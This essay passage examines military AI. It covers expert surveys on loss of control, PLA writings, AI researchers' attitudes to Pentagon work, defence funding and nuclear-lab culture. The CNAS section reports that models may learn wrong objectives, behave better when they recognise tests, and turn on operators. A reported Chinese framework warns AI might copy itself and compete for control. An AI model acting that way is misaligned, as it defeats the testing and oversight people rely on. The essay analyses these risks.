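| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No definite answer to one or both questions | 55 | – | 50% |

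Reiner and Shanahan highlight that 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit, a figure that combines the 34 people in the top two rows. They call this group "a majority of respondents" and write elsewhere that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their personal threshold. The numbers support neither statement, because the 34 are only 31 percent of the full sample of 111, and the 25 who put the risk clearly above their limit are fewer than half of the 56.

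The nine people in the second row are hard to classify, because someone who chose 1 to 5 percent both times might think the risk is 2 percent and the limit 4 percent, or the other way round.

The 55 people who did not answer matter more, because if they all had, the share at or above the limit could have been anywhere from 31 to 80 percent. They may also differ from those who did answer. Someone might decline to name a limit because they think no benefit could justify a catastrophe, or because any figure would be a guess.

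Even so, when respondents chose between developing AI quickly and developing it safely, 38 percent wanted a balance, and only 12 percent, about 13 people, strongly prioritised safety. So at least a dozen of the 25 people who thought the danger exceeded what society should accept did not strongly prioritise safety.

These answers need not be inconsistent. A respondent might expect American restraint to achieve little unless China did the same, and 61 percent of the sample wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI weapons. But nobody asked the respondents to reconcile their answers, so this explanation is a guess.

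### Who answered and who paid

The institute found respondents through its professional networks and referrals from participants. The authors acknowledge that this convenience sample probably contains too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. About 85 percent of respondents deal with the risks and opportunities of AI in their jobs. Officials who rarely think about AI might give lower figures, or none. All the respondents were based in the United States, and 16 answered in an interview, where people may be more eager to sound responsible.

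The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded the survey. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. A funder could hardly change what a retired general believes, but it could influence which questions the survey asks and which results appear in the foreword. Some results do not suit a campaign about runaway AI. Respondents ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries as the main threat to national security, with 72 percent placing it in their top three, compared with 39 percent for humans gradually ceding agency to AI.

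The greatest limitation is that most respondents are practitioners who do not build AI, and they admitted that their own community understands the technology poorly. Many wrote that the government lacks technical staff, depends on what companies tell it and cannot test AI systems independently. One complained that policymakers struggle to tell hype from technical reality. Respondents disagreed about whether their colleagues overrate or underrate AI.

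This group's median of 33 percent is therefore weak evidence of how likely loss of control is, but much better evidence of how worried some experienced American officials are when they can answer in confidence. It also shows that campaigners outside government are not the only people with such worries.

### Why alignment could be harder in military use

The survey's respondents rated testing and evaluation as the most effective protection against catastrophe. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment in national security, gives reasons to think tests may miss the most serious faults.

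The paper distinguishes a misaligned system from one that is merely unreliable. An unreliable system usually gets better as it becomes more capable. But if a targeting system has learned the wrong objective, greater capability only makes it better at finding the wrong targets. Tests may not expose the fault. In one experiment that CNAS describes, an agent in a computer game was trained to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the course. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right instead of to reach the coin, which nobody could have seen while the coin stayed in the same place.

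In war, AI systems often face situations that were not in their training, partly because the enemy creates them on purpose. Developers also normally try to make commercial models honest and harmless, but an army may need a model that keeps secrets, deceives an opponent and helps to use force, though only with proper authority. CNAS considers this harder than ordinary alignment. It also suggests that models might learn bad behaviour from the many stories in which military AI turns on its operators.

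Most of this is extrapolated from civilian research. CNAS says little research has examined whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave, and that models have so far behaved worse in contrived experiments than in ordinary use. But good behaviour in a test isn't fully reassuring, because models increasingly recognise tests and are more likely to behave well when they do.

CNAS still wants the armed forces to use frontier models. It approves of the urgency in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Its recommendations for managing the danger include running exercises that assume a model is working against its operators. It also recommends that agencies consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that a fault in one model does not affect every system. The paper's acceptance of military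 use is more notable than its warnings because its funder, Coefficient Giving, supports a good deal of work on AI safety.

### What Chinese officers and engineers write

Chinese strategists call the military use of AI and related technologies "intelligentisation", and many see it as a chance to overtake the United States. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discuss obstacles.

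Officers and researchers from the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of the 59 articles, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 had authors from elsewhere or gave no affiliation. More than half of the articles came from the armed forces or the arms industry, and their authors probably worked more closely with the hardware than most respondents to the American survey did.

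Many American and Chinese defence experts complain that nobody can explain why a neural network reaches a particular answer. A commander who cannot check a recommendation may ignore a good one or obey a bad one. The experts also doubt that current AI can distinguish fighters from civilians, and they fear that it will hit friendly forces. They expect hackers to corrupt the training data or take over the system, possibly without its owners noticing.

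Experts also have more practical worries. China has not fought a war for over forty years, so the PLA has little combat data for training its systems, and exercises are less intense than real fighting. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy add that the military still keeps some data on paper. Testing can only partly make up for this because engineers cannot rehearse every situation an autonomous weapon might meet. Several researchers also complain that China lacks agreed standards for the tests it can run.

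Bresnick (2024) reviewed over 50 articles for *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* and found that almost every one that discussed escalation predicted AI would make it harder to control. Experts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote that large-scale military use of AI would add to the "uncertainty and uncontrollability" of crises, and scholars from the PLA Air Force agreed. Some thought that countries racing each other would deploy systems before testing them properly, and that a malfunction could then set off a conflict nobody could contain. Others feared that unexpected behaviour in nuclear command systems could cause an accidental nuclear war.

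These warnings departed from official theory. According to Bresnick, Chinese military thinking holds that Beijing can control a crisis and even benefit from one. There is good reason to believe the worry is sincere, because an officer gains little by writing that AI will make crises uncontrollable when PLA theorists say they can be managed.

The fears seem to vary loosely by profession, judging from the authors whose institutions Bresnick names. Military academics write about crises and strategic stability. The vice-chairman of a sensor industry association is more concerned with the quality of Chinese sensors, and a group at Tsinghua University with how far China lags behind other military powers. Bresnick does not break the fears down by profession himself, and there are too few examples to be sure that the pattern holds across all 59 articles.

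The Chinese experts mostly recommend better engineering. They want software that can learn from small amounts of data, networks that survive cyberattacks, common technical standards and dedicated test sites. Some want every supplier to test its component thoroughly before anyone links the parts into a larger system. At least one expert explicitly urges caution in using military AI, and another says its deployment needs restrictions. But the experts generally favour developing it, because they think it offers the PLA its best chance of winning a future war.

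### Why the PLA presses on

Koichiro Takagi, a colonel on Japan's Joint Staff, concludes in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that the PLA's leaders and theorists are enthusiastic about military AI even though they are aware of its problems. He read every article on military theory that the PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, published in 2023. Of about 370 articles, 132 dealt with military AI.

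Writers in the newspaper warned that unmanned weapons could act against their operators' intentions, that biased training data could cause malfunctions, and that fighting could move faster than political leaders can decide. Some argued that a human should stay involved in AI's decisions because AI doesn't understand law or morality and might kill innocent people indiscriminately. Takagi counts the articles on each use of AI, such as 40 on military decision-making, but not those on each danger, so it is hard to tell whether dozens of writers worry about losing control or only a few.

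Takagi also reports why the PLA continues to pursue military AI despite these warnings. Its theorists think the faults of current AI are a poor guide to the future, because bigger models may develop abilities that smaller ones lack. They expect AI to create new forms of warfare, and they believe that a first-class army designs wars while a second-class army responds to them. On this view, a state that waits for the technology to mature will have to fight the kind of war its rivals have designed.

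One of their arguments is that AI may make many problems of conventional warfare irrelevant, just as the motor car ended the seemingly insoluble problem of horse manure in early twentieth-century London. The comparison rightly shows that new technology can make old problems disappear. But it gives no reason to expect that the new problems will be small, and the motor car created many.

### Why a later study found fewer warnings

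Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles for the RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. The articles date from January 2024 to July 2025 and came from newspapers and 16 academic journals in which PLA researchers often publish.

These articles again raised concerns about scarce data and cyberattacks, and also about the people using the systems. A commander who relies on AI may see only the information it selects, which some writers call an "information cocoon". AI may also make mistakes so unlike human ones that its users do not think to look for them. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College stressed that a model cannot take responsibility for what happens, so its users must know its limits and settle in advance who is accountable. The usual remedy proposed was training, for example with a library of cases in which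 people and machines had worked together.

But Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or uncontrolled AI, the dangers that feature heavily in Bresnick's articles. This is probably because the two studies looked in different places, rather than because PLA researchers stopped worrying about these dangers after 2022. Most of Bresnick's search terms paired AI or machine learning with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", so he was bound to find authors who think about escalation. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on engineering journals, where a paper on assigning targets to a swarm of drones has no obvious place to discuss it. They also had to use abstracts or summaries when the full text was not online, and authors may well leave their doubts out of an abstract.

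The tone may still really have changed, because Wang and colleagues also searched the PLA Daily, where Takagi had found warnings about escalation in 2023. They say they cannot determine why PLA researchers are silent about these risks. The researchers may not appreciate the risks, may discuss them only in restricted journals, or may leave them to civilian specialists.

### How far the articles show private belief

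Published articles can understate their authors' worries. Bresnick warns that authors may censor themselves and that the state may remove whole publications. Because openly criticising the PLA can harm a career, he treated recommendations as signs of concern. For instance, he took a call for better testing standards to mean that the author found the present ones inadequate. This is reasonable, but researchers everywhere recommend more research in their own field, and some of these authors may simply have wanted funding.

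Some published concerns have more to do with politics than with the technology. Wang and colleagues report that a group at the National University of Defense Technology warned that autonomous weapons would make military intervention easier, but gave an unnamed "hegemonic country" as its example. A PLA social media account attacked Google for loosening its restrictions on military AI. Someone could make either criticism without doubting Chinese weapons. PLA authors are most credible when they criticise the PLA's own data, testing or doctrine, because such criticism has no obvious value as propaganda.

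Chinese civilian officials openly discuss the risk of losing control of AI. A 2024 safety framework overseen by the country's internet regulator said future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. An expanded version in September 2025 added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. A later expert commentary on the regulator's website said losing control of AI could threaten human survival.

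Chinese President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, The Straits Times reported. In September, a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations urged governments to be cautious with military AI.

Xi and the internet regulator both raise loss of control in public, so the subject cannot be wholly taboo. That makes it more plausible that PLA authors leave it to civilians, or write about its military side only in restricted journals. But official statements have diplomatic uses and are poor evidence of what a missile engineer thinks. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, another version of the same news story, says that Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable. When American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, China Daily, a state newspaper, accused them of trying to preserve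 US dominance.

### What the PLA buys

The PLA keeps buying AI while its researchers write about these dangers. Bresnick cites earlier work by his centre which found that the PLA was acquiring AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, maintenance, navigation and target recognition. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Bresnick and two others more recently reviewed PLA procurement documents and found sustained interest in detecting American naval and space assets.

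The journal authors had particular doubts about using AI for target recognition. These purchases do not make them hypocrites, because an engineer who writes that image recognition is biased probably has no say over procurement, and an army may buy an unreliable system to test it. A purchase also does not show that a system is in use. Wang and colleagues found reports of PLA units using AI in logistics and training, but only conceptual discussions of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of machines.

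Some acquisitions might ease PLA engineers' worries about unreliable AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that in July 2026 The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde described a proposed deal in which Russia would supply combat data from Ukraine in return for Chinese AI capacity. If the PLA receives such data, its engineers will have some of the battlefield experience they say their systems lack. A targeting system that has learned from real combat should make fewer mistakes about whom it attacks, and it is also a better weapon. An engineer who fears unreliable AI can therefore respond by working harder on it.

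### The people who build the weapons

American and Chinese experts describe much the same dangers: fighting that moves too fast for leaders to follow, software that nobody can explain or test properly, and crises that spread as a result. Most also want their own country to have the technology. The main difference is in how researchers learned their views. The Americans answered set questions in confidence, while the Chinese chose what to publish, so comparing the two groups' levels of worry would be a mistake.

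Neither body of evidence includes a confidential survey of people who work in weapons laboratories. Among the American respondents with government service, 13 percent, or about a dozen people, had worked for the Department of Energy. The department runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, but many of its employees have nothing to do with weapons, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report the Department of Energy respondents' views on loss of control separately. Defence engineers wrote some of the articles Bresnick studied, but they were writing for publication. Surveys of whether AI researchers would accept military work do not measure how dangerous they think it is, since people may accept work they think is very dangerous and may refuse it for other reasons. The Chicago poll of 1945 had its faults, but people working on the bomb answered it privately.

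## What draws AI researchers into military work

AI researchers at companies and universities are easier to question than people in weapons laboratories, and between 2019 and 2021 three teams asked them about military work. Few respondents rejected the armed forces altogether, though most objected to autonomous weapons. But many researchers contribute to military systems without being asked to build a weapon, because their employer signs a contract or a Pentagon grant pays for what looks like ordinary science.

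### What they said they would work on

*"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The title quotes respondents' reasons for and against military work. The team used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at companies in six American metropolitan areas, emailed about 4,000 of them in spring 2020, and got 160 replies. Of the 140 people who answered the main question, 38 percent felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and under a quarter felt negative.

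Respondents' willingness to work on a contract depended heavily on the project. Aiken and colleagues showed each respondent one of five contracts, picked at random, that their employer might bid for. Two were for predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief, two were for augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle, and one was for the Pentagon's back office. One contract in each pair was for American efforts and the other was for a joint project with allies, but this made no significant difference to the answers. For the American versions, 86 percent were willing to work on the weather project and 42 percent on the headsets.

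Respondents were also keener on disaster relief than on back-office software, even though back-office software is unlikely to kill anyone. This suggests that they wanted to do good as well as avoid harm, though they may simply have found administrative work dull. Each group had only 19 to 27 people, and the 42 percent who would work on the headsets were eight people.

Autonomous weapons are a much harder case than a headset, because a soldier wearing a headset still decides whether to shoot. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. When asked about researchers in their own country working for its military or intelligence agencies, 58 percent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 20 percent on surveillance tools,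 and 6 percent on logistics.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the opponents of autonomous weapons what they would do if their organisation decided to research them. Three quarters said they would avoid the project, 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1 percent said they would do nothing. Those who would resign or threaten to make up 31 percent of everyone asked about these weapons, including people who did not object to them.

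That last figure probably overstates how many would leave. It includes people who would only threaten to resign, and 80 percent of the respondents worked in academia, where few people will face the situation. The company employees in Aiken and colleagues' survey rarely said they would resign, or threaten to, over any of the five contracts, but none of those contracts was for an autonomous weapon.

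RAND asked software engineers how comfortable they were with a wider range of military uses of AI between logistics and autonomous weapons. According to ExecutiveGov (2022), 1,178 engineers answered the survey between December 2020 and April 2021. They worked at three large Silicon Valley companies or at defence contractors, or had studied at leading computer science departments. CSET later compared the two surveys and reported that RAND's respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with using AI to audit payments, help in natural disasters, manage supply chains and shoot down unmanned weapons. They were much less comfortable with software that recommends a lethal strike to a human, and 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised.

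Lethal uses in general bothered only about a third of the Silicon Valley group, according to RAND's summary, reprinted in UNDEF's *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*. So supervision seems to matter a great deal to engineers. But their ease with protective uses may be misplaced, because the Patriot, a protective system, killed three allied airmen. Being comfortable with a military use also doesn't mean an engineer would be willing to work on it.

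### What a 4 percent response rate can show

| Survey | People invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 3,030 | 524 | 17% |
| Aiken and colleagues, 2020 | about 4,000 | 160 | 4% |
| RAND, 2020–21 | about 107,000, judging from the response rate | 1,178 | 1.1% |

CSET's later comparison gives 164 replies and a rate of 1.4 percent for the 2020 survey, without explaining the change. Either way, nearly everyone who received the invitation ignored it. If r is the share of people who replied, then the share of all those invited who hold some opinion is:

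overall share = r × (share among those who replied) + (1 − r) × (share among those who did not)

Only 4 percent of the people invited to take Aiken and colleagues' survey replied, and 38 percent of those were positive. Positive respondents were therefore about 1.5 percent of everyone invited. The views of the 96 percent who did not reply are unknown, so the true figure could in principle be anywhere from 1.5 to 97.5 percent. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 58 percent of respondents strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons, and the same calculation gives a range from about 10 to 93 percent.

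These ranges overstate the uncertainty, since nobody expects the majority who didn't reply to all hold the same view. But collecting more replies narrows the ranges only if the response rate also rises. RAND had seven times as many replies as Aiken and colleagues, yet its range was slightly wider.

The survey results could be biased if the people who replied think differently from those who did not, and there is only indirect evidence on whether they do. Aiken and colleagues left national defence out of some of their invitations, which made no discernible difference to the response rate. Their respondents also resembled the wider group in where they worked and how large their employers were. RAND told the people it invited that the Pentagon was paying for the study and would have access to the answers. Critics of the Pentagon might have ignored the invitation or welcomed the chance to complain,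 so the direction of any bias is unclear.

The surveys refute the popular story that Silicon Valley as a whole refuses to work with the military. They also show that the type of project matters, because Aiken and colleagues assigned the contracts to respondents at random. But the respondents had all chosen to reply and may not represent the profession, so the surveys cannot show that 38 percent of American AI professionals favour Pentagon work. All the answers also predate ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and AI researchers were not asked these questions in the 2026 survey of national security experts.

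### Interesting problems

Aiken and colleagues asked respondents to describe in their own words the most convincing reason to do Pentagon work. About 65 percent mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 40 percent mentioned research or funding opportunities. When 78 respondents chose from a list the benefits they found personally compelling, they picked interesting problems most often, followed by access to unique resources. Just under half chose civic duty, and a similar share chose the chance to influence the Pentagon.

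The difference may come from the wording of the questions. People asked for a convincing reason may look for one that would persuade others, while people asked what they find personally compelling may be more candid about what they would enjoy. If so, the second list is better evidence of motives. It also fits the scientific curiosity that Rotblat described at Los Alamos.

The military can offer AI researchers things that are hard to find elsewhere. Respondents mentioned unusual data, computing power, and equipment such as military drones, as well as money for research with no immediate commercial use. Others cared about what the work could achieve. In an answer quoted by CSET, one wrote that it could reduce American casualties, strengthen deterrence and shorten the fighting.

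Aiken and colleagues sorted every written reason under either doing good or research opportunities, so it seems nobody gave their own salary as the main attraction. Respondents may have been reluctant to admit that motive in a survey. But people with AI skills can earn a good salary without doing military work, so money probably influences this group mostly through research budgets and employers' contracts.

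The most common reason respondents gave against the work was fear of causing harm, which 59 percent mentioned in their own words. People who felt negative about the Pentagon overwhelmingly worried about how it would use their work. Those who felt positive were more likely to complain about security clearances and projects with too few resources. People who had worked directly on a Pentagon project were more positive than those who had not. The experience may have reassured them, or people with strong objections may never have joined such a project.

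### Arriving through an employer

Nearly all respondents told Aiken and colleagues that they regularly think about the possible consequences of the technology they work on, but only 17 percent always knew who was funding their projects. About 63 percent worked at a company that had held a Pentagon contract since 2015, and about a quarter of respondents had, as far as they knew, worked on one themselves.

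This kind of accidental involvement is easy in AI because the same technique can have many uses. Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) notes that the technology behind an image-recognition program can be used for humanitarian relief or lethal warfare. Language models have even more uses. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for software that lets commanders direct swarms of drones. Toh and Ayoub's *The Business of Military AI* (2026) reports that one successful team, led by the software company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken orders into instructions that machines can follow.

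Some engineers anticipate such reuse. In Defense News' *Cultural divide* (2019), Josh Marcuse, then executive director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, recalled engineers who feared that officials would describe a project as humanitarian assistance and then use it for targeting. He added that these engineers "know how these technologies evolve". Their suspicion makes the results of Aiken and colleagues' experiment harder to apply to real projects, because the respondents who were willing to predict the weather saw only a short description, and a real contract might leave more room for other uses.

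### How much the Pentagon spends, and on whom

Nobody outside the government knows how much the Pentagon spends on AI. Some of the budgets are secret, and AI is now part of so many systems that spending on it is hard to separate from other spending. The department asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, out of a total budget of about $1 trillion. In a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh and Ayoub explain that this figure includes whole drones and weapons, some of which people fly by remote control, but leaves out the AI in many other systems. They estimate that programmes for autonomy, surveillance and intelligence analysis could together cost more than $75 billion over several years.

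Estimates of growth differ even more. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) reports that defence spending on AI nearly tripled between 2022 and 2023. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) gives a sixteenfold rise for the same period, from $269 million to $4.3 billion. The larger increase is in the potential value of contracts, which can include money the Pentagon never spends.

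The contracts below, from Toh and Ayoub's report, also have maximum values:

| Work | Companies | Maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| Headsets combining augmented reality and AI, 2018 | Microsoft, later Anduril | $22 billion |
| Data analysis and AI tools for the Army, 2025 | Palantir | $10 billion |
| Cloud computing, 2022 | Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon | $9 billion |

The headset in Aiken and colleagues' experiment closely resembled the real one in the first row of the table. Microsoft never produced an effective prototype of the real headset, and the Army reassigned the contract to Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and drones.

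Two decades of mergers had meanwhile reduced the older arms industry from more than 75 firms to five, including Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Toh and Ayoub found that Palantir and Anduril have since increased their defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to develop prototype AI agents.

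Companies have their own practical reasons for accepting or refusing military money. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and concluded that they find the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its slow and rigid contracting rules. Bowne, a military lawyer, wanted to make it easier for the Pentagon to recruit such firms. If the rules are among the biggest obstacles, simplifying them would bring more AI researchers into military work even if none of them changed their minds about war.

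### What Pentagon grant calls ask for

University researchers more often deal with the Pentagon through grants. At Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre for AI, the Pentagon supplies 42 percent of research funding. Much of this kind of funding is for basic research, which is done to gain knowledge without a specific application in mind. Widder and colleagues argue that calling the work "basic research" makes it easier for researchers to ignore what the military wants from them.

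To find out what the military wants, they studied its grant calls, the documents that invite researchers to apply for money. They started with 46,175 calls from the US government's public grants website, issued between late 2007 and late 2023, of which 9,292 came from the Pentagon. Keeping only the PDF files left 7,187 documents, too many to read one by one.

They used three tools to decide which calls to read closely. A searchable database let them look for words such as "AI". A program that grouped nearly identical titles picked out funding schemes that the Pentagon repeats each year. A statistical model sorted passages into 40 topics based on which words tend to occur together. They then interpreted the calls they had selected, and describe the results as indicative, not as a measurement of the whole collection.

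One recurring funding scheme is the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship. Its 2024 call invites "ambitious 'blue sky' research" and defines basic research as having no specific application in mind. But the work is also meant to relate to long-term national security needs, lead to revolutionary new capabilities for the Pentagon, and train students for the defence workforce. Another call, for historically Black colleges, sought research on lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and suggested using it to help aim artillery. A third offered basic research money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

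Widder and colleagues think calls like these influence researchers even before anyone wins a grant. Applicants know that proposals that suit the Pentagon's aims have a better chance, so they learn to think about their own field in military terms. The word "basic" also lets them regard the work as unconnected to killing. Widder and colleagues call this a "shelter" from moral questions, though they say they aim more to trace how the two sides come to share an agenda than to attribute intentions.

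They also noticed a pattern they call "one small problem", in which officials praise a technique, point out a flaw that would matter in war, and offer money to fix it. For example, a 2021 call praised reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, for its dramatic success at games such as chess and Go, then questioned whether it would work on practical problems. This may help explain why military work attracts people who care mostly about research. The military's need reaches universities as an open technical question, which researchers can answer without thinking much about who asked.

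A known danger can become a research topic. In funding calls from 2017 and 2018, officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and some calls excluded it altogether. From about 2020, officials treated AI as inevitable and still listed its weaknesses, but now as reasons for more funding.

### The case for basic research

Defenders of Pentagon grants can reply that much of this research has wide civilian uses and that nobody could foresee a weapon coming out of it. One of Aiken and colleagues' respondents credited the Pentagon's basic research with the internet, GPS and Kalman filters, a mathematical method for estimating where something is from noisy measurements. These examples show the civilian benefits, but they don't show that weapons are hard to foresee. The US military built GPS for its own use, and both GPS and Kalman filters help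 guide missiles.

Brain research is a better example. In 2016 the Vannevar Bush call invited research on links between brains and machines, partly to help people recover from brain injuries. Later calls invited it in order to connect soldiers with AI systems. A neuroscientist who applied in 2016 to help injured patients could hardly have predicted the change. But the change also supports Widder and colleagues' argument, since it shows officials steering a field towards combat while calling the work basic research.

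Zhang and colleagues' survey is an even clearer case of military-funded research that is hard to see as a weapon. It found deep distrust of the military among AI researchers, and part of its funding came from the Minerva Research Initiative, a Pentagon programme for social science that Widder and colleagues also examined. A critic could argue that the results help the Pentagon recruit, but almost any knowledge would count as military if that were enough.

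Grant calls also show only what officials hoped to get. Applicants may add a paragraph about the battlefield to satisfy the officials, then do the research they had already planned. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that studying the grants awarded would deepen their analysis. It would show, for instance, whether the winners of the lidar money worked on anything that could help artillery.

The word "basic" is a poor guide to a researcher's responsibility. Someone who answers a funding call that mentions artillery can't plausibly say that military use was unforeseeable, while someone whose equations turn up in a missile thirty years later usually can. Stopping all basic research would do little to disarm the Pentagon. Widder and colleagues report that basic and applied research together receive less than 10 percent of its research and development budget, and that basic research gets about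 a third as much as applied research, which puts basic research below about 2.5 percent of the total.

Gururaja, one of the three authors, acknowledges that military funding partly supports his work, though not this project. His situation shows how hard the money is to avoid, even for someone who has studied its effects, but it is no reason to dismiss the paper.

### Are AI researchers implicated?

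Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, two AI researchers in Montreal, think that discussions of weapons work pay too little attention to "implicated subjects", a term they borrow from the scholar Michael Rothberg. Implicated subjects contribute to a harmful system or benefit from it, without controlling it or directly harming anyone.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia argue that AI research has relied on American military money since the 1960s, and that the techniques it produced are now essential parts of autonomous weapons and targeting systems. Researchers gain from this arrangement through grants, high salaries, travel and social status. In Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia's view, this places researchers between the innocent bystander and the perpetrator, even if they never work on a weapon. The two say they do not want to assign blame, but want researchers to recognise their position and use it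 to help the victims of these weapons.

They recommend refusing military money where possible, forming unions, and organising petitions and strikes, such as the protest at Google over Project Maven. They say researchers who cannot refuse the money should examine how their work serves the military and look for collective ways to "sabotage" that contribution. They expect more of tenured professors than of students, who have less power and more to lose.

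This idea does not clearly separate AI researchers from everyone else. American taxpayers fund missiles, many people own shares in arms companies through their pensions, and Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia themselves accept that most people are implicated in some oppressive system. They could reply, often correctly, that researchers have unusual power to change things. But a person's power over a weapon may have little to do with how much they gain from it. An unpaid volunteer who writes targeting software gains nothing and could stop tomorrow. A professor whose old paper on image recognition helped build a drone may owe a whole career to the paper and can no longer withdraw it. If responsibility depends on what someone can still change, the volunteer is more responsible than the professor.

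Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia also count the people whom weapons kill but not the people whom weapons protect. It would be odd to ask an engineer who works on missile defence to sabotage the project. They openly start from the premise that killing a human being is always a profound and irreparable harm. Many engineers start from a different premise, and nearly 90 percent of RAND's respondents thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression.

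Military funding can bias researchers' judgment even if benefiting from it doesn't make them guilty. A professor whose laboratory depends on Pentagon grants has a strong incentive to believe that basic research has nothing to do with weapons. The belief may be correct, but the professor is badly placed to check it, and so are colleagues and students funded by the same grants.

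## How weapons laboratories make dangerous work feel ordinary

Money and interesting problems help explain why researchers take up military work, but not what happens to their doubts afterwards. The closest study of this is Hugh Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites* (1996), which describes how staff at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California came to find nuclear bomb design normal. Gusterson, an anthropologist, lived among them in the last years of the Cold War. The evidence on AI developers is newer and thinner, and most of it concerns how they divide up responsibility.

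### An activist moves to Livermore

In the early 1980s Gusterson campaigned against nuclear weapons in San Francisco, and his group sent him to a high school to debate a Livermore weapons designer. He was shocked to find that he liked the man, he recalls in a New York Times interview (Dreifus, 2002, *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*). He gave up his plan to do research in Africa and moved to the town of Livermore in 1987, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*. His fieldwork lasted two and a half years (MIT Technology Review, 1997, *Inside the Bomb Factory*).

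Gusterson called his method "deep hanging out". He shared a home with people who worked at the laboratory, ate in its cafeteria, and went to local churches, bars and a singles group, always telling people what he was doing. His first contact, a weapons designer whose child attended Stanford, talked about his life for three hours and then led him to others. Gusterson asked everyone he interviewed to suggest more people. MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed* reports that he eventually recorded over 100 interviews. Finding people through their friends makes sense in a secretive community, but it may miss those who kept to themselves or had already left in disgust.

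Many of the designers were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. One had escaped from North Korea when he was young and wanted to help fight communism. Others liked the equipment and the support staff, or found the physics intoxicating, much as Oppenheimer had found the hydrogen bomb "technically sweet". One former Vietnam protester had finished graduate school when physics jobs were scarce. He chose nuclear weapons over conventional ones because he reasoned that conventional weapons actually kill people, whereas nuclear weapons save lives by strengthening deterrence.

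Some recruits, then, had a moral argument for the work before they started, and others found support for it nearby. Many of the scientists were Christians deeply convinced that their work was moral, according to the University of California Press' summary of *Nuclear Rites*. Yee (1998), in a review of *Nuclear Rites*, notes that Livermore's churches took a very different position from their national organisations. A designer who worried about the bomb was therefore unlikely to hear it condemned at a local church.

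### What secrecy does to conversation

New staff had to obtain a Q clearance, which allowed them to see secret nuclear data. Gusterson treats the process as a rite of passage. In a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, he writes that secrecy turned scientists into a privileged but isolated elite and made them loyal to the group. He says it also put them under a vague surveillance, and that they could come to monitor themselves. But the laboratory applied its rules unevenly, he adds, and individuals interpreted them very differently.

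The same website has extracts from Debra Rosenthal's *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990), which describe the security rules at two other weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia. It was an infraction to leave a safe's dial on the last number of the combination or to keep a radio with a built-in tape recorder in the office. Sandia fired people after three infractions. One man had to take a bundle of papers with him when he went to the toilet. Following rules like these could easily take up much of a conscientious person's moral attention.

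Gusterson told Dreifus that secrecy could also create great distance in scientists' marriages and cause a lot of pain, though he thought physicists were often distant to begin with. Scientists could not discuss their work in any detail with the people best placed to question it, such as a spouse or a friend from university. The colleagues they could discuss it with had all chosen to do weapons work themselves.

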